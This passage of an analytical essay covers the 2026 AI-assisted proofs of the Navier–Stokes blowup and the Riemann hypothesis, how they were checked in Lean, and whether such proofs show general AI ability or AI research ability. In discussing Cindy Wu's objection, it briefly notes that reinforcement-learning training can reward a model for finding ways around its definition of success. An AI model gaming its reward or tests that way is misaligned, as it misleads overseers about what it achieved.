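They started from a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had developed for building singularities from an infinite sequence of layers. Each layer is a well-behaved solution with a smooth force, and the combination blows up, but the combined force may not be smooth. Sums of waves can have the same problem. The functions sin(4ⁿx)/2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, are all smooth, and they shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. But their steepest slopes double each time, and the sum is so jagged that it has no slope anywhere. The remaining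 task was to find layers that produced a blowup and whose forces added up to a smooth one.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge were working on the same step, using several companies' AI models. By August 22 they had a Lean-checked proof of blowup for the Euler equations. They had planned to spend longer on a readable version, because the first proof Buckmaster got from a model was, he said, "the most horrendous I have ever read". After word of their progress reached OpenAI, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their results just before midnight on September 7, about twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement.

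OpenAI acknowledges that rumors of a solved Millennium problem prompted its own attempt. It credits Buckmaster and Alpöge with getting the Euler result first and claims the Navier–Stokes result for itself. Buckmaster's statement appears to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have had access to work that he and Alpöge had done using OpenAI's models. The parties gave Quanta Magazine conflicting accounts of what happened.

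Even if OpenAI heard only the rumor, it was useful, because someone who hears that a problem has been solved knows it is worth spending millions of dollars on. The 88 hours therefore measure how fast the agents could finish a problem that looked ready to be solved, after people had found a promising route. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

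Soon after OpenAI's proof, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution on November 20. Williams thinks it would have been huge news on any other day, but Alpöge also announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that day.

### The route to the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge had wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student. According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), his timeline of the proof runs from October 6, 2026, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16, though he and Claude had already been working together for months. OpenAI also proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, in October.

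Alpöge started from an easier, already solved version of the problem. It concerns solutions to equations modulo a prime q, where only remainders on division by q matter, rather than primes themselves. For example, usually about q pairs (x, y) satisfy y² = x³ + x + 1, and the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis is that the number of pairs differs from q by at most 2√q. For q = 7 there are four pairs, which is within the allowed range of 2 to 12. André Weil proved the general statement for curves in the 1940s, and Pierre Deligne extended it to higher dimensions in the 1970s.

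Sergei Stepanov found a much simpler proof for many curves in 1969. He constructed a polynomial with a zero that repeats many times at every solution, as the zero of (x − 3)⁵ does at x = 3. The number of times a zero repeats is its multiplicity. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with multiplicity, so if every solution is a zero of multiplicity m, there are at most D/m solutions. For example, if the degree is 10,000 and the multiplicity is 100, there are at most 100 solutions.

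Alpöge describes his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a descendant of Stepanov's argument. The obstacle was multiplicity. Mathematicians usually detect it by differentiating the polynomial repeatedly, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge had recognized one of OpenAI's recent arguments about primes as Stepanov's method without multiplicity, so he knew that multiplicity was the missing part.

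He looked for a replacement in a toy setting, where he had a short new argument for the results of Weil and Deligne. In outline, it aims to show that a sum M of values t(x), one for each remainder x modulo q, is not much larger than √q. It works with a chain of k remainders,

x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + … + xₖ₋₁xₖ

Let N be the sum of the products t(x₁)t(x₂)…t(xₖ) over all choices that make the chain zero modulo q. Fourier analysis then gives

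qN = Mᵏ + R

where R is a remainder term. By Alpöge's account, geometry forces N and Mᵏ to have opposite signs, so Mᵏ cannot be larger than R in size. If no t(x) is larger than 1 in size, R is at most q^((k+3)/2). Taking k-th roots shows that M is at most q^(1/2 + 3/(2k)). A chain of three gives only the trivial bound q, but a chain of thirty gives q^0.55, and longer chains come as close to √q as anyone likes.

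Ordinary whole numbers lack that geometry, so Alpöge planned to get the same effect from automorphic forms. These are highly symmetric functions, a little like sine waves but on more complicated spaces. A theta lift turns an automorphic form for one group of symmetries into a form for another. Alpöge and Claude found that each lift could serve as one more degree of multiplicity, so they needed a chain of lifts and had to work out how long to make it.

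Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X. The chain grows with X, reaching 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge wrote that this one line would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

### From the chain to the zeros

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a map of the proof by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, shows how this leads to the zeros. The argument uses weighted counts of primes such as

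G(x) = Σ Λ(n)(x/n − 1) − x log x + (1 + γ)x

The sum runs over whole numbers n up to x. Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p, and zero otherwise. The constant γ is about 0.577. The terms after the sum subtract its expected size, so G measures how far the primes depart from their average behavior. When x is a million, the sum is about 12 million, and the Riemann hypothesis implies that G is within about 50 of zero.

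A zero with real part β greater than 1/2 would make G swing up and down, with swings that grow roughly like x^β. If β were 0.6, the swings near x = 10²⁰ would be on the order of 10¹², whereas the hypothesis allows only about 10¹⁰. Showing that G never rises much above √x on long enough stretches would rule out such zeros. How far G falls does not matter, because any such zero would also make it rise too far.

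The chains of theta lifts, together with several other parts of modern number theory, give that upper limit. It applies to certain positive combinations of sums like G, over ranges from some large number Y to Y^1.5. A separate argument shows that any zero to the right of the critical line would contradict the limit. Zeros to the left need no further work, because the zeros come in mirror pairs on either side of the line. The method also covers related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, for which the same statement is part of the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

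### What Alpöge and Claude each did

Alpöge chose the toy setting, saw the connection with Stepanov and steered the work toward automorphic forms. By his own account, he has little of the mastery the proof needs, and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. When describing the parts in which Claude was the expert, he was partly paraphrasing a summary that he warned might make no sense. According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on AI and mathematics, the result seems to have required its human guide's expertise, unlike other recent AI results.

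Claude's earlier failure on the same problem fits that judgment. In August, with encouragement but no mathematical guidance, it tried 650 ideas and made no progress on the hypothesis itself. It succeeded in the autumn, working with Alpöge. But his involvement may not fully explain the difference, because the model may have improved in between and OpenAI's October results had given him a new starting point. Nobody has reported running the autumn model on the problem without him.

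Claude contributed mathematical ideas as well as labor. The length of the chain was one, and Alpöge counts tens of similar moments. He could not have written out the proof himself in those six weeks, and judging by what happened in August, Claude would probably not have found the route by itself. The proof is good evidence of what an expert and a model can do together, but weaker evidence of what either could do alone.

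### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with a short announcement and no paper. Williams thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The announcement was little help to specialists, one of whom told Quanta Magazine, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities announced "full confidence" in the proof in a statement endorsed by the two organizations that support Lean and Mathlib. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code. Two tools had confirmed that its main theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. The checkers used an exported copy containing only the proof's logical steps, so any malicious code hidden in the original files could not have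 affected them.

In mathlib, the Riemann hypothesis states that if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. (The statement excludes 1 because zeta has no proper value there and Lean assigns it one by convention.) To know what the 17 million lines prove, a reader needs to inspect only this statement and the definition of zeta.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the exported proof takes up about 62 gigabytes. An independent checker called nanoda took 28 minutes to check it on 80 processor threads. A newer one, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. Breitner had only just written con-leche, which is itself formally proved correct. An older version of con-leche could not process the file because it did not support a kind of definition used in the proof, but the newer version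 accepted the whole proof.

Many reports said the unreleased written version was more than 250,000 pages long, a figure from Alpöge's announcement that Romero repeated. Alpöge later said it was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real figure as 60,000 pages. Alpöge had decided he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, so he went for length, and he suspected that most of it was unnecessary.

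He was right, at least about the Lean version. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. A more readable edition has 300,000 lines. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all six checking programs he used accepted the compact edition. The original 17 million lines therefore mostly reflected how the first proof was written rather than how much argument the theorem needs.

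### Attempts to explain the proof

A shorter Lean proof is still code, and several mathematicians have started rewriting the argument for people to read. Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide the day after the announcement and a 265-page version the next day, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide covers only the original hypothesis and uses the language of classical number theory where possible. It explains how the hypothesis follows from one main inequality for a weighted sum over prime powers. It then reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, but does not fully prove any of them.

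A much shorter account, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), followed on December 2. It builds on Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide. Holtz samples a weighted sum over certain primes only at the fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256 and so on) and shows that even this sparse sample would reveal a zero off the line. According to the abstract, one arithmetic bound is still missing.

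Both accounts therefore stop at about the same place. People can now read why an upper bound on the prime sums would prove the hypothesis. The hard part is proving that bound through the long chains of theta lifts, and readers still depend on the Lean code for it. Alpöge also relied most on Claude for this part.

The day before Holtz's paper appeared, Jack Thorne, a Cambridge number theorist who works on automorphic forms, lectured there on the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the department's main lecture theatre. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the proof's ideas to take years. But progress in the first two weeks was faster than that forecast might suggest, and AI systems did much of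 the work of shortening and explaining the proof.

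## The case that hard proofs show general ability

Mathematicians have only begun to learn from the 2026 proofs, but some people have already drawn conclusions from them about AI in general. One is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction and whose statement on the Riemann proof Mowshowitz quotes. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explained why he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Noam Brown, who works at an AI lab and helped build OpenAI's first reasoning models, drew a more cautious conclusion when Patel interviewed him in September for *Noam Brown* (2026).

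None of them sets out the whole case step by step. Combined, it goes like this:

1. The systems that found the recent proofs are general language models. They also write code and prose, and nobody built them only to prove theorems.
2. Blind search cannot reach a long proof, so whatever guides these models must include real knowledge of mathematics.
3. The training that gave them this knowledge should work for anything that people can definitely test.
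4. People can test AI research, and it resembles the mathematics these models do best. It rewards persistence and connecting known ideas, and it does not need new theory.

If all four steps hold, AI systems will become very good at building AI, and the systems they build could then be good at everything else.

### One model, many problems

Good evidence supports the observation in step 1. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it tried the same internal model on every Millennium Prize problem still open and a few other important problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), published a month earlier, covers fields as different as coding theory, group theory and operator algebras.

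In a Chinese translation of the interview by 程 (2026), *OpenAI推理之父最新访谈！数学只是多智能体时代的开胃菜*, Brown says that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run succeeded mainly because of a very strong general model. The run used 10,000 agents, but he gives the multi-agent system less than 10% of the credit.

That figure is an insider's judgment, because OpenAI has not tried the problem with a single agent. Its published measurements stop at about 16 agents. On some tests, four agents finished in half the time at twice the total cost, and sixteen showed a similar tradeoff, slightly less efficiently. If speed kept rising with the square root of the number of agents, 10,000 agents would be 100 times as fast as one, and a single agent would have needed about a year (8,800 hours). Brown warns that there is little good evidence about teams this large, but the pattern fits his view that the extra agents mostly saved time.

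He also expects the benefit to depend on the type of work. Mathematics divides well among agents, and web research divides even better, but he doubts that having 10,000 agents write a novel together would help much. An effort on the scale of the Navier–Stokes run may therefore achieve much less in some other fields, even with the same model.

Step 1 does not establish how good the models are at their other tasks, since a model that proves theorems and writes prose may be far better at one than the other.

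### What guides the search

The Navier–Stokes agents used 130 billion tokens, which Patel compares to one person thinking full time for 4,000 years, but the number of possible proofs is far larger. In the earlier example of a 20-step proof with 30 options at each step, 130 billion tokens would cover only about one in every 5 × 10¹⁹ sequences, even if each step took only one token. Many real proofs are much longer, so blind luck is not a serious explanation.

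The arithmetic shows that something guided the search. The claim that mathematical knowledge guided it is an inference, best supported by proofs that connect distant subjects. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better than a grid. 南 (2026) reports in *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动* that OpenAI's model found better arrangements by combining discrete geometry with algebraic number theory. It is hard to see how a system could do that without knowing a good deal about both fields.

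Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website on Erdős's problems and had criticized an earlier OpenAI announcement, offered a different explanation. He wrote that the AI succeeded because it kept exploring directions that people would have judged not worth more time. Even the shortened record of its reasoning is more than 75,000 words long. Bloom's explanation is compatible with step 2, since a system can be both knowledgeable and persistent, but it attributes more of the success to search.

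Proving some hard theorems takes much less guidance, as EQP's short proof of the Robbins conjecture showed. Step 2 is more convincing for a proof like the one for Navier–Stokes, but even then it shows only that the model knows mathematics. A system could know a lot of mathematics and still be bad at running a company.

### Anything with a definite test

Yudkowsky claims that the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalize to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. People had named such a proof in advance as a warning sign, and he compares it to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the uranium is not immediately deadly, but the danger is that the company might be able to use the same process to enrich it further.

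This prediction is about a training method and does not imply that a model trained on mathematics is already good at other testable work. To get a model that designs good circuits, for example, a lab might still have to write tests for circuits and train the model on them.

Some evidence suggests that the method extends to harder problems. In the interview, Patel guessed that OpenAI had trained its model on many problems with checkable answers, none nearly as ambitious as a Millennium problem, and Brown agreed. Brown measures progress by how long a problem would take a human mathematician. *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员*, 许's Chinese summary of the interview, reports that by this measure models have improved about tenfold a year, from school problems that take five seconds to Olympiad problems that take 100 minutes. Brown had not expected a model to solve a Millennium problem until about 2028.

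All of that progress is within mathematics, but step 3 needs the method to work in other fields. Patel has since given a more relevant example. Developers first built reasoning models to solve high school mathematics and simple coding problems, and people now use them in many other areas.

A model needs problems of the right difficulty as well as a test. Brown points out that it learns nothing from a problem it can solve in a second. If a model solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts, the variance of its pass-or-fail scores is p(1 − p). The variance is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time but less than 0.01 when it succeeds 99% of the time, when the attempts differ too little for the model to learn much from them.

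AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, avoided this problem by learning from games against itself, so its opponent was always equally strong. Language models have no such endless supply of problems, and Brown thinks this may keep them from pulling ahead of people as quickly as game-playing programs did. He thinks labs can find ways around the shortage, and says they have not really run into it yet.

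The tests also have to be quick enough to run many times. A clinical trial is a definite test of a drug, but it takes years, whereas AlphaProof trained on tens of millions of formal statements. And some work, such as deciding which question deserves attention, has no definite test. So even if Yudkowsky is right, step 3 would show less than general ability, but the rest of the argument only needs it to cover AI research.

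### From mathematics to AI research

Patel accepts that AI has made most of its progress in the parts of mathematics that depend heavily on checking, such as finding counterexamples. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel replies that AI has solved a Millennium problem without those abilities.

Patel also thinks the limitation matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, so inventing group theory did more for them than settling any single conjecture. AI labs mainly want to know whether a new recipe makes training more efficient or models smarter. In his view, deep learning has needed little new theory to progress over the last 15 years, so a machine that worked through a long list of well-defined problems would be far more valuable to a lab than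 to a mathematics department.

One of Patel's examples is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Researchers introduced it in 2017, but many had already noticed that attention, its main component, could carry information across long sequences and let more of the training run in parallel. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A system that kept combining known ideas might therefore have found it before researchers did.

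The example relies on hindsight, though. Douglas knows which combination worked, while a researcher in 2015 had many to choose from and had to train a network to test each one. A proof assistant can reject a bad proof without any experiment.

This difference is the main reason Brown expects less than Patel does. He sees mathematics as limited almost entirely by thinking, whereas machine-learning researchers also have to train models and wait for results, and some experiments cannot start until others finish. Suppose that experiments take a fraction f of a project's time and that AI makes the rest of the work s times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

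1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

If experiments take a third of research time, even infinitely fast thinking can only triple the speed of research. 许 reports that Brown does not expect research to become 100 times faster overnight. He considers even a threefold speed-up enormous, and does not rule out a 50% or tenfold speed-up.

The formula assumes that better thinking doesn't reduce the number of experiments needed, which is probably too pessimistic. Patel asked how much progress would suffer if OpenAI had a hundredth of its computing power but employed the smartest people in the world. Brown said it would slow down noticeably, but not by a factor of 100. Good researchers can evidently make up for some missing experiments by choosing the remaining ones well. How much AI can do the same depends on its research judgment, which a proof does not directly test.

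Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, raises a different difficulty in another of Patel's interviews. As 张 reports in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, he distinguishes research with a clear, measurable goal from open-ended science, where nobody can specify the goal in advance. His example is the origin of GPT, OpenAI's series of language models. DeepMind was trying to reach intelligence through games when Alec Radford of OpenAI chose to train a network to predict the next piece of text.

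That choice needed little new theory, so it fits Patel's description of how the field advances. But it meant deciding which goal to pursue, which took more than skill at well-defined problems. Step 4 is therefore strongest for improving a known recipe. Such improvements alone could still matter a great deal. O'Neill and the two other researchers in the discussion, John Schulman and Beren Millidge, all found it plausible that AI researchers would become ten times as productive within two years. For now, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes coding agents as speeding up the company's research but performing unevenly.

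### Patel's answers to his critics

Patel published *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* on November 24, 2026. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same. A reader named Jim, who uses AI every day at work, wrote that he was not seeing anything like what Patel described.

Patel largely agreed with him about the present. He said that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 is a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium problems but can't be his video editor. But he thinks AI that is good at AI research could make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and he expects the result to be general in the way that people are.

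So even Patel thinks that hard proofs show only a narrow ability in the systems that find them, though he expects it to produce a general one soon. This answers Jim, but by Patel's own account, the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 made AI better at basically everything and still left it narrow, and another improvement of the same size might do so again. Forecasters also disagree about how soon AI could become better than any human expert. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that achieves this before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

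Cindy Wu objected to the core of step 4. She argued that someone has to define a score before anyone can improve it, and that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into scores that a model cannot game. Patel replied that good measures already exist. One is the loss on text the model has not seen, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each word that came next. He also suggested measuring how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, how fast a model that had read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity, and how many open mathematics problems a model can solve.

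Loss is easy to calculate and hard to dispute, but it measures prediction, so a lab would still have to test separately whether the model could edit a video. The video game test is closer to what Patel needs because it measures learning. Counting solved mathematics problems does not help, because the dispute is about whether success in mathematics indicates general ability.

Patel's other answer is that improvements in learning tend to be general. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, and it was also good at predicting text and generating images. If most improvements are like that, labs can find them with narrow tests and see gains on a much wider range of tasks. But the transformer is famous because it worked so widely, so it is weak evidence of how often an improvement on one test carries over to others.

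He has firmer evidence on data. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026, using perhaps as much as $100,000 of computing. They found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better synthetic text, improvements that machine-learning researchers can make without expertise in other subjects.

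That supports step 4 better than the transformer does, because filtering data takes patience, many small tests and very little theory. But the study covers only pre-training. Wu also asked about environments, the practice tasks that labs use for reinforcement learning. For those tasks, someone has to define success in each kind of work, and training can reward the model for finding ways around the definition.

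## The case that hard proofs show search in a checkable field

In mathematics, a proof assistant can define success exactly, which leaves a model little room to get around the definition. Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, thinks this explains much of AI's success there. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, calls the Riemann proof amazing. But he argues that it depended on an exceptional mathematician's guidance, on the proof assistant Lean, and on mathlib, which hundreds or perhaps thousands of people built over several years. Few other fields have such tools, and he doubts the approach would work as well in biology, business or robotics.

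This view is most plausible if it grants that the models know a lot of mathematics. They could have gained that knowledge by having machines check millions of their attempts during training, and they could now use it to search for proofs, with further checks guiding the search. Both the training and the search would work much worse in a field without good checks. On this view, a famous proof would be strong evidence of mathematical ability but weak evidence of ability in other fields.

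### What the Riemann proof depended on

Marcus is right that Alpöge's guidance mattered, but most of the year's other results needed much less. According to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarizes, most of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. One very hard proof's need for expert help does little to support the broader claim about checkable fields.

Marcus also complains that the proof is 250,000 pages long. That figure comes from Alpöge's announcement and refers to a written version that Alpöge called unreadable and did not release. Rubinstein records that Sernau's team released its much shorter Lean version three days after Marcus wrote.

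In *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, the pseudonymous neuroscientist Neuroskeptic (2026) explains how the proof assistant Lean can help a model search for a proof as well as check it. The model can try any approach, because Lean will reject a false proof, and each lemma that Lean accepts is a secure base for the next. People see only the successful attempts, and Neuroskeptic assumes that a vast number failed.

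The blog post *Who verifies the verifier?* describes a simpler system from Google DeepMind that works entirely this way. A language model writes a proof in Lean, Lean checks it, and the model uses the error messages in its next attempt. The system solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems and proved 44 of 492 open conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. It failed on over 90% of each set, but these failures matter little because Lean can identify which proofs are correct.

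Nobody outside Anthropic knows how far the Riemann proof relied on this kind of loop, because the company has not published the full logs. Other results show that a model can find hard proofs without Lean. At the 2025 Olympiad, the models from OpenAI and Google wrote their proofs in English. OpenAI's model also disproved the unit distance conjecture in ordinary language, and nine people checked the argument. Claude's August result on the zeros of the zeta function was written as a paper before it was put into Lean.

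These cases count against the claim that AI needs a formal checker to do difficult mathematics. They do not show that it could have learned this without any checks, because developers had trained the models on problems with checkable answers. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that people can train for many Olympiad problems, so the problems test originality less than they seem to. The Olympiad results therefore suggest that fairly weak checks can be enough, and other fields may have such checks even if they have nothing like Lean.

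Marcus's point about mathlib holds up better. The short version of the Riemann proof adds about 76,000 lines to a library of more than two million. The proof presumably uses only part of that library, but people had clearly done a lot of the groundwork. AI systems can now write formal mathematics themselves, so the next such library might not take years to build. But biology has no language in which a machine could check whether a claim about a cell is true.

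### The comparison with Deep Blue

Marcus says the Riemann proof reminds him of 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. He calls that victory an amazing use of brute force that "didn't generalize to all that much else". People had once expected a champion chess program to be far more versatile.

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether any chess program would ever be able to beat everyone. He guessed that one might, but that it would also have general intelligence. If someone asked it to play, it might reply, "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

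Deep Blue chose its moves by looking ahead at its own possible moves, the opponent's replies and so on. It rated the positions it reached with a scoring formula designed for chess, and assumed that each player would pick the move that led to the best score for that player.

A shortcut let the program skip most positions. Suppose it has found that move A guarantees a score of at least 1. If it then finds that one of the opponent's replies to move B would leave it with a score of −2, it can reject B without looking at the other replies. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking eight moves ahead, four for each player, leads to 35⁸, or about 2.3 trillion, positions. If the program always examines the best moves first, the shortcut reduces this to about 3 million. At 100 million positions a second, roughly Deep Blue's speed, the search would take three hundredths of a second instead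 of more than six hours.

Hoane and Hsu (2001), two of Deep Blue's designers, credit its success to custom search chips, many processors working in parallel, deeper searches of selected lines, a complex scoring formula and a database of grandmaster games. None of this gave it any broader understanding of chess. Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, noted that it could not say whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. (It never will, because bishops move diagonally.)

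Davis was writing after an earlier match in 1996, which Kasparov won. He thought the program had already disproved Hofstadter's prediction, but that Kasparov's victory supported Hofstadter's deeper point. Kasparov had stepped back from the individual moves to work out where the program was weak. Deep Blue won a year later, so a machine without that ability could still beat the best player who had it.

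After Deep Blue won the first game of the 1996 match, Hofstadter changed his mind about chess rather than about computers. He told The Spokesman-Review, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't."

The Riemann proof resembles Deep Blue's victory in some ways. Chess and formal proof both have exact rules for success, and both machines did an enormous amount of computing and drew on knowledge that people had collected. But "brute force" poorly describes how a language model finds a proof. Far more depends on the model's judgment, because it has to come up with its own steps, while a chess program chooses from the short list of moves that the rules allow.

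A language model also learns that judgment from text on almost every subject, whereas Deep Blue's designers built its scoring formula for chess, and the formula was useless for anything else. A language model can answer Davis's question about the bishop, prove a theorem and then talk about poetry, much like the program Hofstadter imagined.

Even so, a model that can do many things may not need all of them to prove a theorem. AlphaProof solved hard Olympiad problems but could not hold a conversation. Hofstadter mistakenly assumed that a task he found intellectually demanding must require general intelligence. Treating a hard proof as a sign of general intelligence may repeat that mistake, even if the model turns out to be quite general for other reasons.

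Marcus also understates how much people later got out of Deep Blue's approach. Searching ahead with a good guide carried over to other problems, even though the hand-written chess knowledge did not. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, Drew McDermott (1997) observed that many people were rushing to insist that the machine was not intelligent and that its victory had no bearing on the future of AI. The first claim has held up better than the second, because DeepMind later combined game-tree search with a network's learned judgment, first for Go and then for chess, and AlphaProof applied the same combination to Lean.

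This makes Go a closer comparison than chess. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", after a surprising move that DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo learned its judgment, as language models do, but it could only play Go. So even learned judgment that surprises experts can be narrow.

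Others draw the opposite lesson from Deep Blue. Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes result a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", which Scientific American took to mean a major change in how people think about machine intelligence. He and Marcus could both be right, because a result can transform one field and have little effect on others.

### Ord on the work above proof

Toby Ord finds a similar limit within mathematics in his essay *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, published in August 2026, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results. He describes the automation of mathematics as a series of stages. Leading mathematicians once spent about half their working lives on numerical calculation, which machines took over completely during the 20th century. Over the last 40 years, programs such as Mathematica have taken over most symbolic manipulation, including solving equations and finding integrals.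 AI is now starting to automate proof.

Ord considers asking the right questions more important than proof, and opening new fields most important of all. A calculator is better at arithmetic than any mathematician but cannot prove anything, so a machine that excels at one kind of work may be no good at the next.

To show why asking questions is a separate skill, he imagines a machine that can prove any true statement in a microsecond. If statements are 80 symbols long and use an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 10¹⁶⁰ possible strings, and the machine could try only about 3 × 10²⁷ of them in the roughly 100 trillion years before the last stars burn out. Most of the strings are nonsense, but there would still be far too many meaningful ones to try. Mathematicians manage because they go almost directly to the promising questions.

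Ord says there is very little evidence either way on whether AI systems can do this, partly because no good benchmark exists. Without one, labs also have no good reward for training the skill. If he is right, mathematics is checkable only after someone has chosen the question.

Ord also argues that finding a question can be half of the work or more. The answer to a yes-or-no question is at most one bit of information, so if a theorem takes 200 bits to state, the question already contained at least 199 of them. If mathematicians were 99% sure of a conjecture beforehand, the answer adds only about 0.08 bits on average. But this measures how much people learn from a "yes" or "no" and ignores how hard the answer is to find. When the task is to find a proof, his method counts the whole proof as the answer, and a long proof contains much more information than the question.

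Ord's examples of new fields are more persuasive. In the 19th century, mathematicians began to study spaces with more than three dimensions, curved spaces and fractals. Ord thinks someone could have explained the key ideas to Euclid in an afternoon of drawing in the sand, yet they took another two thousand years to appear. Coming up with them evidently did not depend on the ability to carry out a very long argument, one of the main strengths of current AI systems.

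### What Patel's reply concedes

Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium problem without being able to ask powerful questions or open new fields. This was a week before the Riemann announcement, so he meant Navier–Stokes. His reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI needs those abilities before it can do anything important.

In his reply, Patel also concedes more than Ord claimed, since he assumes that AI lacks these abilities, while Ord had said only that there was little evidence of them. If AI can solve a Millennium problem without these abilities, solving one is no evidence that it has them. Patel still expects rapid progress because he thinks AI research mostly consists of well-defined problems. He and Ord therefore disagree less about what the proofs show than about how much a machine can achieve by solving problems that people have already posed.

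The Riemann proof does not change this, because Riemann posed the question in 1859. The proof could still be evidence against Ord if it required a new kind of mathematics. Terence Tao said in March, in an interview that Williams quotes, that mathematicians were fairly sure a proof would need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Language models had already found such connections, most clearly in the unit distance problem. Only a new kind of mathematics would be a sign of the abilities Ord considers most important.

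### Testing the view outside mathematics

Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on verification would help mathematics more than other fields. He was right, but Yudkowsky's view also implies that AI will improve first at work people can test conclusively, so the lead in mathematics does not show whose view is correct. They disagree about how much other work people can test this way, and especially about whether they can test AI research this way.

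Neuroskeptic gives a good reason to expect slower progress in sciences that depend on data. A mathematician can build on a thousand lemmas that Lean has checked without the conclusion becoming any less certain. Scientists can never be completely sure of their data, so each finding they build on adds doubt. If 30 independent findings each have a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 4%. Repeating experiments can improve those odds, but it takes time and money. Neuroskeptic expects physics to benefit sooner, because so much of it consists of getting the mathematics right.

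The three fields Marcus names differ in how hard their results are to check. A camera or a simulator can often show whether a robot has picked up a cup. A biologist can test whether a drug kills a cell, though the test is slower than running Lean. It may take years to find out whether a business strategy was good, and even then nobody knows what would have happened without it. If progress depends on checking, AI should improve faster at robotics than at business strategy, and it would be a mistake to treat all fields outside mathematics alike.

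Some of Marcus's evidence about usefulness is weaker. He quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the Riemann hypothesis does not help anyone negotiate a contract or prepare a corporate tax return. The theorem doesn't help with those jobs, but the model that helped prove it might, and people can test that directly. Marcus also notes that Anthropic's stock barely moved in after-hours trading. Investors were judging the company's future profits, which could stay the same even if the model were very capable.

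Patel agrees that AI's strengths are narrow for now. Responding to objections, he says that information technology makes up about 1% of the economy and that well-defined coding tasks are only a small part of that. Williams raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

Marcus's view already allows for machine proofs of famous conjectures, however hard, so more of them would not count against it. Expert-level work in a field where only fallible people can judge the results would count against it, especially if nobody had trained the model for that field. So would a question first posed by an AI that mathematicians then spent years on.

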